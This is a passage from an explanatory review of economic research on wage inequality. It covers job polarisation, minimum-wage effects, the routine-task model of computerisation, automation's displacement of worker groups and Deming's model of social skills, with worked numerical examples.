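Many economists responded to these criticisms by revising the technology account. In the revised account, computers replace workers in middle-paid occupations while employment grows at the top and bottom of the pay scale, a pattern called job polarisation. *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* (Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz, 2013) tested whether these shifts in employment could explain the changes in wages.

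The decline of middle-paid occupations again fits poorly with the timing of changes in wage inequality. These occupations have been shrinking relative to others since at least 1950, but wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. They then continued to shrink smoothly, while the pay gap between the middle and the bottom rose sharply until about 1987 and then fell.

The newer account holds only if changes in demand for an occupation change its pay, and those changes in pay change the overall distribution of wages. Mishel and colleagues compared changes decade by decade and found little or no relationship at either step. Low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, had almost all of their pay growth in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. Their share grew mainly in the 2000s, when their pay was falling. A large and growing part of the rise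 in wage variance also occurred within detailed occupations rather than between them.

Elsewhere, Mishel and colleagues attribute rising inequality to policy, including the lower minimum wage and weaker unions. Their results on occupations do not establish this, because technology can change pay within an occupation by changing the work people do. Workers displaced by technology could crowd into service jobs, which would raise employment there while lowering pay. But the results are evidence against using employment by occupation as a guide to wages, as many forecasts about AI do.

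### The top and bottom halves of the distribution

Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008), in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, replied to Card and DiNardo and to Lemieux by separating two gaps that a single measure of inequality combines. The 90/50 gap is the difference in log pay between the worker at the 90th percentile and the median worker, and the 50/10 gap is the difference between the median worker and the worker at the 10th percentile.

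The 50/10 gap widened quickly in the first half of the 1980s and mostly stopped growing after 1987, a pattern that fits a one-off event. But the 90/50 gap among men grew by about one log point a year from 1980 to 2005 and accounts for about 80 per cent of the rise in men's hourly wage inequality in that period. Overall inequality seemed to level off in the 1990s because the bottom had stopped falling behind, while the top kept pulling away.

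A wage floor could hardly have caused most of a change that took place above the median. Autor and colleagues found that from 1973 to 2005, a fall of 10 log points in the real minimum wage went with a rise of 7.4 log points in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. That close relationship had been among the main evidence for the institutional view. But only 2.6 of the 7.4 log points were in the lower half, and 4.8 were in the upper half, where the minimum wage should matter least. Controls for a time trend, the supply of graduates and unemployment reduced the figures to 2.3 and 1.0 respectively, but the upper-half effect remained statistically significant. Autor and colleagues concluded that something else must be driving part of the correlation. Congress may have let the minimum wage fall because of the same labour-market changes that were widening pay gaps. Lee had also found an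 odd relationship in the upper half when he compared states, so he advised caution.

Looking at the upper and lower halves of the distribution separately also reduces the conflict with Lemieux. Autor and colleagues agree that changes in the workforce pushed up residual inequality after 1989, but they found this effect mostly in the lower half, where it hid a narrowing of pay differences within groups. Lemieux's reweighted data show the same pattern, with the 50/10 gap falling and the 90/50 gap rising. The variance combines these opposite movements, so little seems to have changed.

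Differences by age also support the supply-and-demand explanation. Between 1980 and 2005 the college premium rose by 29.9 log points among workers with under ten years of experience and by 23.0 among those with 20 to 29 years. The relative supply of graduates had grown 26.7 log points less in the younger group. Autor and colleagues estimate that each log point of slower supply growth within an age group raises its premium by 0.282 log points, which predicts a difference of 7.5 log points, close to the actual 6.9. The minimum wage probably contributed too, since it clearly affected the premium among younger workers, but they detected no effect among workers with 20 or more years of experience.

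Autor and colleagues cite an estimate by Card, Lemieux and Riddell that the decline of unions explains about 14 per cent of the growth in the variance of men's wages from 1973 to 2001, and a smaller share for women. They also note that DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux, who in 1996 ranked institutions as the most important cause of rising inequality in the 1980s, did not attribute most of the rise to institutions.

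### A model with education, technology and the minimum wage

Vogel (2023), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, put the rival explanations into one equation by adding the real minimum wage, m, to the canonical model. For 1963 to 2017 he estimates

ln(college wage / non-college wage) = −0.556 · ln(C/H) − 0.195 · ln(m) + 0.021 · year + constant

A 10 per cent fall in the real minimum wage therefore raises the premium by about 2 per cent, or by as little as 1.4 per cent in other versions of the equation. The minimum wage lost 27 per cent of its real value between 1979 and 1989. These estimates imply that the loss raised the premium by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent, about a third of the 13.4 per cent increase over the decade. Slower growth in the supply of graduates than in the 1970s explains about half of the increase.

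Including the minimum wage also removes most of the unexplained slowdown in demand growth. Without it, the estimated yearly effect of demand growth on the premium falls from 2.4 per cent in data ending in 1987 to 1.8 per cent in data ending in 2017, whereas with it the estimate falls only from 2.2 to 2.1 per cent. Earlier researchers had made the model fit by letting the trend bend in 1992, the practice that Francis criticises, while Vogel uses an observable variable instead.

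Few workers earn the minimum wage, so an effect this large needs an explanation. In Vogel's model, people leaving unemployment start on the minimum and move up when they meet a new employer. Their new wage depends partly on the value of what they produce and partly on their current wage, which they can fall back on if negotiations fail. If a worker produces 1.00 an hour and captures a quarter of the difference between that and the current wage, a minimum of 0.45 leads to a next wage of 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55, or 0.59, and then to 0.69. With a minimum of 0.40, those wages are 0.55 and 0.66. The loss from the lower minimum shrinks with each job but doesn't disappear, and it takes years to spread because people change jobs infrequently.

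Vogel tested this prediction by comparing American states from 1979 to 2018. If a change in the minimum wage affected only people earning it, his main coefficient would be 1. His estimates are 1.1 to 1.3 over one year and 2.7 to 3.0 over nine years. The share of wages earned at the minimum is about 4.6 percentage points larger for non-graduates than for graduates, so a coefficient of 3 means that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum lowers the premium by about 1.4 per cent in the long run. That matches the bottom of the range from national data.

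This agreement matters because the national estimates alone are fragile. Autor and colleagues had also included the minimum wage and found no significant effect when they allowed demand to follow a flexible, S-shaped trend. Vogel reran their data with trends of varying flexibility and found a significant effect with every trend except the S-shaped one. Francis found that yearly changes in the supply of graduates barely affect the premium. In Vogel's national results, the supply coefficient over one year is −0.06, close to Francis's −0.05, but it reaches −0.49 when he compares years six apart. Survey noise or slow adjustment by employers would be expected to produce this pattern.

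The published version, Vogel (2025), is more cautious. The working paper gave the minimum wage a "central role" in shaping the premium, while the article's abstract gives it only "a role" and emphasises effects on real wages that grow over three years. The article also finds that the minimum wage helps to explain the fall in less educated workers' real pay in the 1980s, which the canonical model does not explain well. The working paper's model assumes that a higher minimum doesn't reduce employment. *The Minimum Wage and Inequality Between Groups* supports this for state and federal increases since 1979, but the assumption might not hold for much larger ones.

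### What would separate technology from institutions

Both sides can now accept that the lower half of the wage distribution widened in one burst while the minimum wage was falling, and that the upper half kept widening for at least two decades afterwards. They still disagree about how much of the 1980s rise in the college premium was due to technology. National data can't settle this, because the minimum wage fell, unions shrank, the supply of graduates slowed and computers spread at almost the same time.

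Evidence is more useful when it comes from places where only institutions or only technology changed. States with different minimum wages use much the same computers, which makes Vogel's comparison of states more persuasive than his national equation, though states that raise their minimum may also differ in other ways. In Norway, broadband arrived in different areas at different times while national wage rules stayed the same. Autor and colleagues note that employers in other rich countries also hired a growing share of skilled workers within the same industries, so American institutions alone can't explain the shift in demand. If pay gaps widened less in countries that kept strong unions and high wage floors, the difference would roughly measure how much American institutions contributed. Records that follow individual workers from job to job would also help, since Vogel has not directly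 tested whether the effects of the minimum wage spread through job changes.

The effect of unions is the hardest to separate from that of technology. Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante argued in 2001 that technology weakened unions, because skilled workers had less reason to bargain jointly with less skilled colleagues once they could earn more by bargaining individually. If so, part of the 14 per cent that Card, Lemieux and Riddell attribute to unions is due to technology. To separate the two effects, economists would need cases in which unions lost members for a reason unrelated to technology, such as a change in state law.

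## The task model of Autor, Levy and Murnane

By the late 1990s economists had strong evidence that industries, firms and plants with more computers also employed more graduates. Most of them called this pattern skill-biased technological change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) agreed with critics that this reading "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause". It does not explain what computers do, or what people do with them, that makes employers want graduates. To explain the pattern, they started with the tasks that make up a job and asked which of them a machine can perform.

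### Routine and non-routine tasks

A computer follows stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency. The Jacquard loom of 1801 worked this way, weaving patterns from punched cards. Modern computers apply the same principle to words and numbers at enormous speed, but throughout the period that Autor and colleagues studied, someone still had to write the rules first. They therefore call a task routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed rules. Adding up a column of payments and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line are both routine in this sense.

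Many other tasks are non-routine because nobody can write the rules for them, although most adults can do the work. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." People drive through city traffic and read scrawled handwriting on cheques without being able to explain how they do it, so a programmer has no rules to turn into code.

The term is narrower than its everyday meaning. A janitor's day may be monotonous, but the job is non-routine because each room presents the cleaner with a different arrangement of objects. A bookkeeper needs training to calculate accounts correctly, yet the calculation is routine. Crossing this distinction with the one between manual and mental work gives four kinds of task:

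| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive tasks | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others |
| Expected effect of computers | Replace workers | Make workers more productive |
| Manual tasks | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning, truck driving |
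| Expected effect of computers | Replace workers | Little effect either way |

Computers help with non-routine mental work because that work uses routine information as an input. A lawyer who can search every relevant case in minutes writes a better brief, so an hour of the lawyer's judgement becomes worth more.

A machine can replace a worker without doing everything the worker does. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's job although they could not check a signature or make conversation. Firms can also turn a non-routine task into a routine one by controlling the surroundings, for instance by having every part arrive at the same spot on the line. The boundary between routine and non-routine tasks therefore moves with technology and with the way firms organise work. Whether it still holds for AI that learns from examples is a separate question.

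Nineteenth-century office technologies created a great deal of routine information work, and employers hired clerks to do it. Computers reversed this pattern because, although they created even more of this work, they could also do it.

### The model step by step

Let L_R be the amount of routine work that people do, L_N the amount of non-routine work, and C the amount of computer capital, measured by the routine work it can do. Output is

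Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) · L_N^b

The number b, between zero and one, is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. Because L_R and C are added together, a computer is a perfect substitute for a person in routine tasks. Routine and non-routine work are only partial substitutes, and more of one makes the other more productive.

Firms can buy any amount of computer capital at a price p, which falls over time for reasons outside the model. No firm will pay a person more for a unit of routine work than a computer would charge for it, so the routine wage equals p. Writing θ for the ratio of routine to non-routine input, (L_R + C)/L_N, the two wages per unit of work are

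routine wage = (1 − b) · θ^(−b) = p

non-routine wage = b · θ^(1−b)

Dividing the non-routine wage by the routine wage gives θ · b/(1 − b), so the relative wage for non-routine work is proportional to θ. By the equation for the routine wage, θ must rise by 1/b per cent for each 1 per cent fall in p. If b is 0.5, a fall of 10 log points in the price of computers raises both θ and the relative wage for non-routine work by 20 log points. The routine wage falls by 10 log points and the non-routine wage rises by 10.

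Workers differ in how much of each kind of work they can do, and each chooses whichever pays better. Economists call this sorting by comparative advantage. Suppose that a unit of either kind of work first pays one dollar, and that the price of computers then falls by 10 log points. Three workers might fare as follows:

| Worker | Units an hour, routine | Units an hour, non-routine | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
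|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | $10.00 (routine) | $9.05 (routine) |
| B | 10 | 9 | $10.00 (routine) | $9.95 (non-routine) |
| C | 10 | 12 | $12.00 (non-routine) | $13.26 (non-routine) |

Worker B changes jobs and earns almost as much as before, while worker A would gain nothing by switching and bears the full wage loss. Because people like B leave, human labour in routine tasks shrinks even though the economy uses more routine input. Computers supply all of the increase and also replace the workers who left.

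If graduates are relatively better at non-routine work, the college wage premium rises. Worker A's loss is also an example of how technology can lower a worker's real pay, which is hard to explain with the canonical model.

The assumption that computers and workers are perfect substitutes in routine tasks is too strong to take literally. Autor and colleagues cite an estimate that the real price of computing power has fallen more than a trillionfold, and no wage has fallen nearly as much. They need only the weaker claim that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones.

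The price of computers is the same for everyone, so a single national history could not test the model. Autor and colleagues therefore let b vary between industries. Suppose b is 0.7 in one industry and 0.3 in another, and customers of both buy 2 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in the product's price. With the non-routine wage held fixed, a fall of 10 log points in the price of computers cuts costs by 7 log points in the routine-heavy industry and 3 in the other, and sales grow by 14 and 6 log points respectively. The routine-heavy industry then uses 17 log points more routine input and 7 more non-routine labour, while the other uses 13 and 3 more. Industries that began with more routine work should thus buy more computers and shift their staff further towards non-routine work. The extra non-routine hiring depends on sales growing by more than costs fall. If sales grew by less, the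 industry would need fewer non-routine workers.

### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

Autor and colleagues measured tasks with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose examiners had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose one rating for each kind of task and applied the 1977 scores to every year's workforce. The ratings have no natural unit, so Autor and colleagues converted each into a rank in the 1960 distribution, which makes the 1960 average 50. A later average of 60 means that the typical worker's job would have ranked at the 60th centile in 1960.

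| Kind of task | Rating used | Change 1970–1998, in centiles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Responsibility for direction, control and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | −4.9 |

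Interactive work, which Deming later made central to his account of social skills, grew most. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. After 1970 most of the change happened within industries, as the model predicts, so the growth of industries such as finance cannot fully explain it.

Industries that did more routine work in 1960 also tended to make more use of computers later. Across 140 industries, those with a routine-task share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997, a difference of about 13 percentage points in the share of staff using a computer. The relationship is statistically clear, but it explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

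Industries that computerised faster also changed their mix of tasks faster. In the 1990s analytic input rose by 2.45 centiles a decade in the average industry, but the estimates imply a rise of only 0.07 in an industry where computer use did not grow. Computer use also accounted for the whole decline in routine work within industries. Autor and colleagues accept that firms choose their computers and tasks together, so these associations do not prove that computers came first. A firm that had already decided to reorganise might buy computers as part of the plan.

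Autor, Levy and Murnane used the 1960s as a check, because computers could hardly have changed most industries' work by then. None of the four relationships was statistically significant in that decade, which they found reassuring. The check is less convincing for analytic work than for routine work, because the coefficient linking analytic input to later computer use was 7.5 in the 1960s and 9.1 in the 1970s, though both estimates are imprecise. Some industries that would later computerise heavily may have been moving towards analytic work anyway.

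Rising education might have produced the same shifts, if firms had hired college graduates and then given them more interesting work. To test this, Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of four levels of schooling. Among high school graduates, faster computerisation went with much less routine work and more interactive work, but was not linked to a change in analytic work. Most of the computer-related change in interactive and routine tasks took place among people with the same schooling. Only 24 per cent of the change in analytic tasks did, so most of that change came from hiring more educated workers. The estimates for college graduates were inconclusive, perhaps because their jobs already ranked near the top.

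Jobs also change while keeping the same title. In the Department of Labor's 1976 career handbook, secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. In the 2000 edition, many of them trained new staff, did research on the internet and took on work that managers had once done. To measure such changes, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 ratings with the 1991 revision. Occupations where computer use grew fastest lost the most routine cognitive work and gained some analytic and interactive work, but computer use hardly affected routine manual work.

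### Where the 60 per cent comes from

Autor and colleagues report in their abstract that their model can explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college labour between 1970 and 1998. They first estimated how much larger the graduate share of employment is in industries and occupations with more non-routine and less routine work. They then multiplied those estimates by the task changes predicted from computerisation to get the increase in demand for graduates. They compared this increase with the growth in demand that the canonical model implies, which is 3.8 log points a year for 1980 to 1998 if the elasticity of substitution is 1.4.

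The computer-related part was 2.29 log points a year, or 60 per cent of 3.81. The calculation covers 1980 to 1998, not the 28 years in the abstract, and the share changes a great deal with the choices behind it:

| Period and task changes counted | Demand growth explained, log points a year | Share if elasticity is 1.4 | Share if elasticity is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–98, computer-related, between occupations | 0.76 | 20% | 23% |
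| 1980–98, computer-related, between occupations | 1.39 | 36% | 58% |
| 1980–98, computer-related, between and within occupations | 2.29 | 60% | 95% |
| 1980–98, all observed changes, between and within occupations | 1.51 | 40% | 63% |

The elasticity matters because the task calculation assumes that employers need a fixed number of graduates for a given mix of tasks, whatever graduates cost, which amounts to an elasticity of zero. The 60 per cent figure comes from comparing that calculation with a benchmark that uses an elasticity of 1.4. A consistent comparison would use zero for both and give 95 per cent, but hardly anyone believes that employers ignore relative pay.

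Changes within occupations matter even more. They supply 0.91 of the 2.29 log points, but that figure is the change the regressions attribute to computers, not the change the examiners recorded. In the examiners' ratings, analytic content within occupations fell slightly, which cancelled the effect of declining routine work and left a net contribution to the demand for graduates of about zero. Computers can explain more than the total change only if something else offset part of their effect. In their working paper, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001) put the share explained for 1970 to 1998 at 30 to 40 per cent. They call the final calculation illustrative, and a range from a fifth to three-fifths describes the evidence better than the headline figure does.

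The estimates by decade also do not answer Card and DiNardo's objection about timing. With an elasticity of 1.4, growth in demand for graduates slowed from 4.65 log points a year in the 1980s to 2.76 in the 1990s, while the part that Autor and colleagues attribute to computers, counting only shifts between occupations, rose from 0.70 to 0.98. Their model explains which tasks computers take over much better than it explains the timing of the surge in the college premium.

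### What the job descriptions miss

The examiners covered service jobs thinly, defined some ratings vaguely and left out important skills. The ratings also match the model's task categories only loosely. The mathematics rating represents all analytic work, although medical diagnosis and legal writing depend on many other skills. The finger dexterity rating represents routine manual work, but among its examples in the examiners' handbook are packing eggs for shipment and baking from recipes, and a machine could not necessarily do either task by following rules.

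When Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a blend of several similar ones, the broad pattern held, but some results weakened. Routine cognitive work was then significantly related to computers only in the 1990s, and interactive work was already significantly related to them in the 1960s, before computers should have mattered. The comparison of 1977 with 1991 has another problem, because examiners chose which occupations to rate again partly by whether they expected them to have changed. Autor and colleagues had to assume that the other occupations, which made up 27 per cent of employment, had not changed at all. They point to German surveys, which record tasks in far more detail. Using those surveys for 1979 to 1999, the economist Alexandra Spitz found that computers replaced repetitive work and complemented analytical and interactive work in Germany too.

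Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, rebuilt the series and extended it to 2009. Between 2000 and 2009, routine cognitive input kept falling, from 42.6 to 39.5 centiles. But analytic and interactive work stopped growing, with analytic input moving from 64.2 to 63.9, even though computers were still getting cheaper. Autor and Price had not expected this and left it unexplained. It fits the slower growth of the college premium over those years better than it fits the idea that computers steadily raise demand for non-routine work.

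In their figures, women's work changed much more than men's. Between 1980 and 2009 routine cognitive input fell by 20 centiles among women and 7 among men, as women left clerical jobs for professional and managerial ones. This shift may help explain the narrowing gender pay gap, which Card and DiNardo had cited as evidence against the technology explanation, although women's rising education and work experience would have moved many of them into such jobs anyway.

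### Job polarisation

If technology simply favours skilled workers, low-paid employment should shrink. In the task model, computers can replace workers in routine jobs, many of which are in the middle of the pay scale, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and machine operation. Cleaners and waiters earn less, but nobody could write a program to do their work, so the model is compatible with job polarisation.

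Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, found this pattern in Britain from 1975, with the best-paid and worst-paid occupations both gaining shares of employment. They estimate that the change in the mix of jobs can explain half of the rise in the log pay gap between the 90th percentile and the median, and a third of the rise between the median and the 10th percentile. Acemoglu and Autor document similar shifts in the United States and across the European Union. Britain's schools, unions and wage rules differed from America's, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on specifically American institutions. The British result does not rule out institutional causes, however, because Britain's unions also weakened in the 1980s.

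The model alone does not predict the growth in low-paid service jobs. Computers have little direct effect on non-routine manual work, so these jobs grow only if displaced workers move into them or customers buy more services. Autor and colleagues' measure of non-routine manual work fell in every decade to 1998. Autor and Price found a small rise after 2000.

In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found strong job polarisation in the United States between 2000 and 2010, weaker polarisation until 2016 and none afterwards. Since then, low-paid and middle-paid occupations have lost employment share, while managerial, professional and technical jobs have grown. Low-paid service jobs stopped growing after 2010, and Deming, Ong and Summers attribute this to rising labour costs. Retail lost 850,000 sales workers between 2013 and 2023 as shopping moved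 online. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 per cent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024.

As the task model predicts, routine office work has kept shrinking. Secretarial and back-office jobs have lost more than half of their share of employment since 1990. The prediction of growth in low-paid jobs failed, but it had always depended on extra assumptions. Deming and colleagues found that the mix of occupations changed more slowly from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880. It changed much faster between 1940 and 1970, when people were leaving farms and offices were hiring clerks.

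### A general version with three groups of workers

The 2003 model does not represent cleaners and waiters separately, because Autor and colleagues left non-routine manual tasks out of the equations. In their 2011 handbook chapter, Acemoglu and Autor replaced the two kinds of task with a continuous range, from the simplest to the most complex, and divided workers into low, medium and high skill. Each group does the tasks in which it has a comparative advantage, so low-skill workers do the simplest tasks and high-skill workers the most complex. Machines or workers abroad can take over any part of this range that they can do more cheaply.

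In the basic version the economy spends the same amount on every task. A group's total pay is then its share of tasks multiplied by total output. If Y is output, M the number of medium-skill workers, and I_L and I_H the points where their stretch of tasks begins and ends,

medium-skill wage = (I_H − I_L) · Y / M

Suppose that low-skill workers do the simplest 30 per cent of tasks, medium-skill workers the next 40 per cent and high-skill workers the last 30 per cent. Machines then take over 10 per cent of all tasks, from the middle of the medium-skill workers' range. Medium-skill workers now do 30 per cent of tasks instead of 40, so their pay falls by a quarter relative to output. Their real pay also falls unless the machines raise output by at least a third.

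Some displaced workers would compete for tasks just outside their old range, at lower pay. If they took three percentage points of tasks from the low-skill group and two from the high-skill group, the low-, medium- and high-skill shares would settle at 27, 35 and 28 per cent, with 10 per cent for the machines. Relative to output, medium-skill pay would be down 12.5 per cent, low-skill pay 10 per cent and high-skill pay about 7 per cent. Cleaners' pay can therefore fall relative to output even if machines do no cleaning, because former clerks now compete for cleaning jobs. How the loss divides between the groups depends on whether displaced workers are better suited to simpler or more complex work.

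The canonical model is the special case of the 2011 model in which each skill group always does the same tasks. Without that restriction, a technology that makes one group more productive can lower another group's pay, because the first group takes over some of the second's tasks. Inventors in the 2011 model can also respond to wages and to the supply of skills, so technology need not favour educated workers. Acemoglu and Autor give the example of nineteenth-century factories, which replaced skilled artisans with workers who needed little training.

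Researchers disagree about whether these effects reach wages through occupations. Acemoglu and Autor find that occupation accounts for a growing share of the differences in American pay, while Mishel and colleagues find that much of the rise in wage variance occurred within detailed occupations. Both findings can be true if total wage variance grew, but the second limits how much any model based on occupations can explain.

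### The wage losses of displaced groups

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, moved from occupations to groups of people. They divided American workers by sex, age, education, race and birthplace, and estimated how many of each group's tasks automation had taken over since 1980. An industry adds to a group's displacement when the group earns much of its pay there, the group does more than its share of the industry's routine jobs, and automation has cut labour's share of the industry's income.

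A group might earn 40 per cent of its pay in an industry where automation cut labour's share by 20 per cent, and be 1.5 times as concentrated in that industry's routine jobs as the average worker there. Its displacement from that industry is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20, or 12 per cent. A group that earns 10 per cent of its pay there, and has half the average concentration in routine jobs, has a displacement of 1 per cent.

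Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the relative wage declines of groups specialising in routine work, in industries that automated quickly, account for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. This is the strongest evidence linking displaced tasks to pay, because it tracks the wages of the people whose work machines took over. Their explanation also doesn't require rapid productivity growth, whereas the canonical model has trouble explaining the wage changes without it. A machine that does a task only slightly more cheaply than a worker can take over the whole task while raising productivity very little.

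The estimate concerns differences in average pay between groups, so it leaves out widening gaps among similar workers, such as those among graduates that Katz stresses. It does not necessarily contradict Vogel's estimate for the minimum wage in the 1980s, which covers a shorter period and a single pay gap. It is harder to establish what lowered labour's share of income in each industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement was still linked to wages after they allowed for weaker unions and for firms' growing power to set prices. But an industry that automates its routine jobs also removes many of the workers who used to join its unions, which makes the effects of automation and weaker unions hard to separate.

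## Deming's case for social skills

The task model treats reasoning and dealing with people as one category of work, which computers make more valuable. The Harvard economist David Deming separated them because they seemed to fare differently after 2000. High-paying occupations in the United States had gained little or no share of employment since then, and some economists concluded that demand for cognitive skill had weakened, perhaps because firms had finished installing their computer systems.

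In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming (2017) traced the slowdown to technical work. The share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs rose by 1.33 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, then fell by 0.12 points between 2000 and 2012. Over the same twelve years, the share in all other managerial and professional jobs rose by 2.87 points, a slightly faster yearly pace than in the 1990s. Managers, teachers, nurses, therapists, physicians and lawyers, who spend much of their time dealing with people, were among the fastest-growing groups.

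Like the task model, Deming's explanation starts from the idea that computers take over work whose rules a programmer can write down. Nobody can write down the rules for judging a colleague's mood or a patient's worries. People do this using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to infer from behaviour what someone else is thinking. That described the limits of software well in 2017, though AI has since made it less certain. Cleaning is also hard to automate, so this difficulty alone does not explain why employers would pay well for social skills, but Deming's model offers a reason.

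### Workers who trade tasks

Earlier models usually treated communication as a separate kind of task, or social skill as one more ability with its own price. In Deming's model, social skill makes it easier for people to divide other work between them, and communication is not an output in itself. The model therefore implies that if two workers produce the same amount, the one who spends longer in meetings has less social skill.

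The model borrows from David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which countries gain by specialising in what they produce relatively well and exchanging it for the rest. Here the traders are two workers, and they trade the tasks that make up a job. Each worker needs every task done. For worker j,

output in task i = A_j · α_j(i) · time spent on it

A is cognitive skill, which raises a worker's productivity in every task equally, and α is the worker's aptitude for one particular task. Tasks run from 0 to 1, starting with those at which worker 1 has the greatest relative advantage. Deming assumes that worker 1's productivity relative to worker 2's follows

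γ(i) = (A₁/A₂) · e^(θ(1 − 2i))

θ measures how much productivity varies across tasks. If the workers have equal cognitive skill and θ is 1, worker 1 is 2.7 times as productive as worker 2 at the first task, equally productive at the middle one and 0.37 times as productive at the last. If θ is 0, cognitive skill alone determines who is more productive, so neither worker has a relative advantage at any task and they gain nothing by sharing out the work.

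Work loses value when one worker hands it to another, because people misunderstand requests, duplicate effort or deliver the wrong thing. Deming uses S, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of a task's value that remains after the handover, and sets it equal to the product of the two workers' social skills. If each has a social skill of 0.82, S is about 2/3, so about a third of the value is lost.

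A worker hands over a task only if the other's advantage at it outweighs this loss. Writing ω for worker 1's wage relative to worker 2's, trade stops at two points, i_L and i_H, where

γ(i_L) = ω / S

γ(i_H) = S · ω

Worker 1 does the tasks below i_L for both of them, and worker 2 does the tasks above i_H for both. Each does the tasks in between for themselves. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other removes ω and cognitive skill, leaving

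share of tasks not traded = i_H − i_L = −ln(S) / θ

When S is 2/3, −ln(S) is 0.405. If θ is 1, the workers therefore do not trade 41 per cent of tasks, and if they have equal cognitive skill, each specialises in about 30 per cent. If θ is 2, the untraded share falls to 20 per cent and each specialises in about 40 per cent.

In Deming's model, workers with equal cognitive skill who trade tasks each produce e^(θ·t²) times what they would produce alone, where t is the share of tasks that each hands over.

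| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks not traded, S = 2/3 | 41% | 20% |
| Gain over working alone, S = 2/3 | 9% | 37% |
| Tasks not traded, S = 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| Gain over working alone, S = 0.8 | 16% | 48% |

Raising social skill, S, from 2/3 to 0.8 increases output by about 6 per cent when θ, the variation in productivity across tasks, is 1 and by about 8 per cent when θ is 2. Social skill therefore raises output more in jobs where productivity varies more from task to task.

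Deming interprets θ as a measure of how unpredictable a job is. Some engineers and programmers apply explicit rules repeatedly, which takes high cognitive skill but leaves little scope for trading tasks. A manager or consultant faces a changing mix of problems, and colleagues will be better at some of them. θ may also have risen in every occupation, because computers took over the predictable parts of the work. Case studies of firms that adopted information technology support this, since many of those firms moved skilled staff into flexible teams and gave them a wider range of duties.

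The model therefore predicts that socially skilled people will move into non-routine jobs, and that the return to social skill will rise over time. It also predicts that cognitive and social skill are complements, meaning each raises the value of the other. For example, a 9 per cent gain from trading is worth $1.80 an hour to someone who would produce $20 alone, and $3.60 to someone who would produce $40.

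### The growth of socially intensive jobs

Deming measured how much social skill each occupation requires by averaging four ratings in the 1998 version of O*NET: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and awareness of other people's reactions. He then split occupations at the median for social skill and again for mathematics. The share of employment in occupations high in social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, with 7.2 points from jobs that also required a lot of mathematics and 4.6 from jobs that did not. Jobs high in mathematics but low in social skill lost 3.3 points, so jobs low in both must have lost about 8.5.

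Wage data help to rule out a shortage of engineers as the explanation for the decline in the less social technical jobs. Employers facing a shortage should have bid up engineers' pay, but real median wages in jobs high in mathematics and low in social demands rose by only 5.9 per cent over the 32 years, compared with about 26 per cent in jobs high in both. Employment and pay both grew faster in the more social jobs, which suggests that demand for them increased.

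Socially intensive jobs still grew strongly when Deming left out all managerial, health care and education occupations, so the growth of hospitals and schools does not explain the whole pattern. He also found that socially intensive jobs grew at every level of pay. Trade, offshoring and the shift towards services explain only part of the trend.

The timing fits less well with the puzzle Deming began with. On his measure, social work in the economy rose by 24 per cent between 1980 and 2012, and analytic work by about 11 per cent. But in the 2000s social work grew by only about 2 per cent, while analytic work declined modestly. The change after 2000 was therefore mostly a fall in technical work rather than a surge in social work, and it did not last. STEM jobs grew quickly again after 2010, which Deming and colleagues attribute mainly to software and computer jobs. They found that socially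 intensive professional jobs kept growing too, so demand for social skill did not have to come at the expense of demand for technical skill.

Deming's ratings also make it hard to say which feature of these jobs employers wanted. Across occupations, the correlation between social intensity and routineness is −0.68, so the growth of social jobs largely overlaps with the decline of routine ones. His routineness score combines how automated a job is with how much it involves repeating the same activity. Computer scientists rank as much more routine on this score than on the ratings that Autor, Levy and Murnane used, so the claim that technical jobs shrank because they were routine depends partly on the choice of measure.

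### Pay and social skill among individuals

An occupation can grow without employers paying individual workers any more for social skill. To test whether employers do pay more for it, Deming used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which followed 11,050 of the people in his sample through their working lives. The survey didn't test social skill, so he combined four measures: how outgoing people considered themselves in 1981, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many high school clubs they had joined, and whether they had played school sports.

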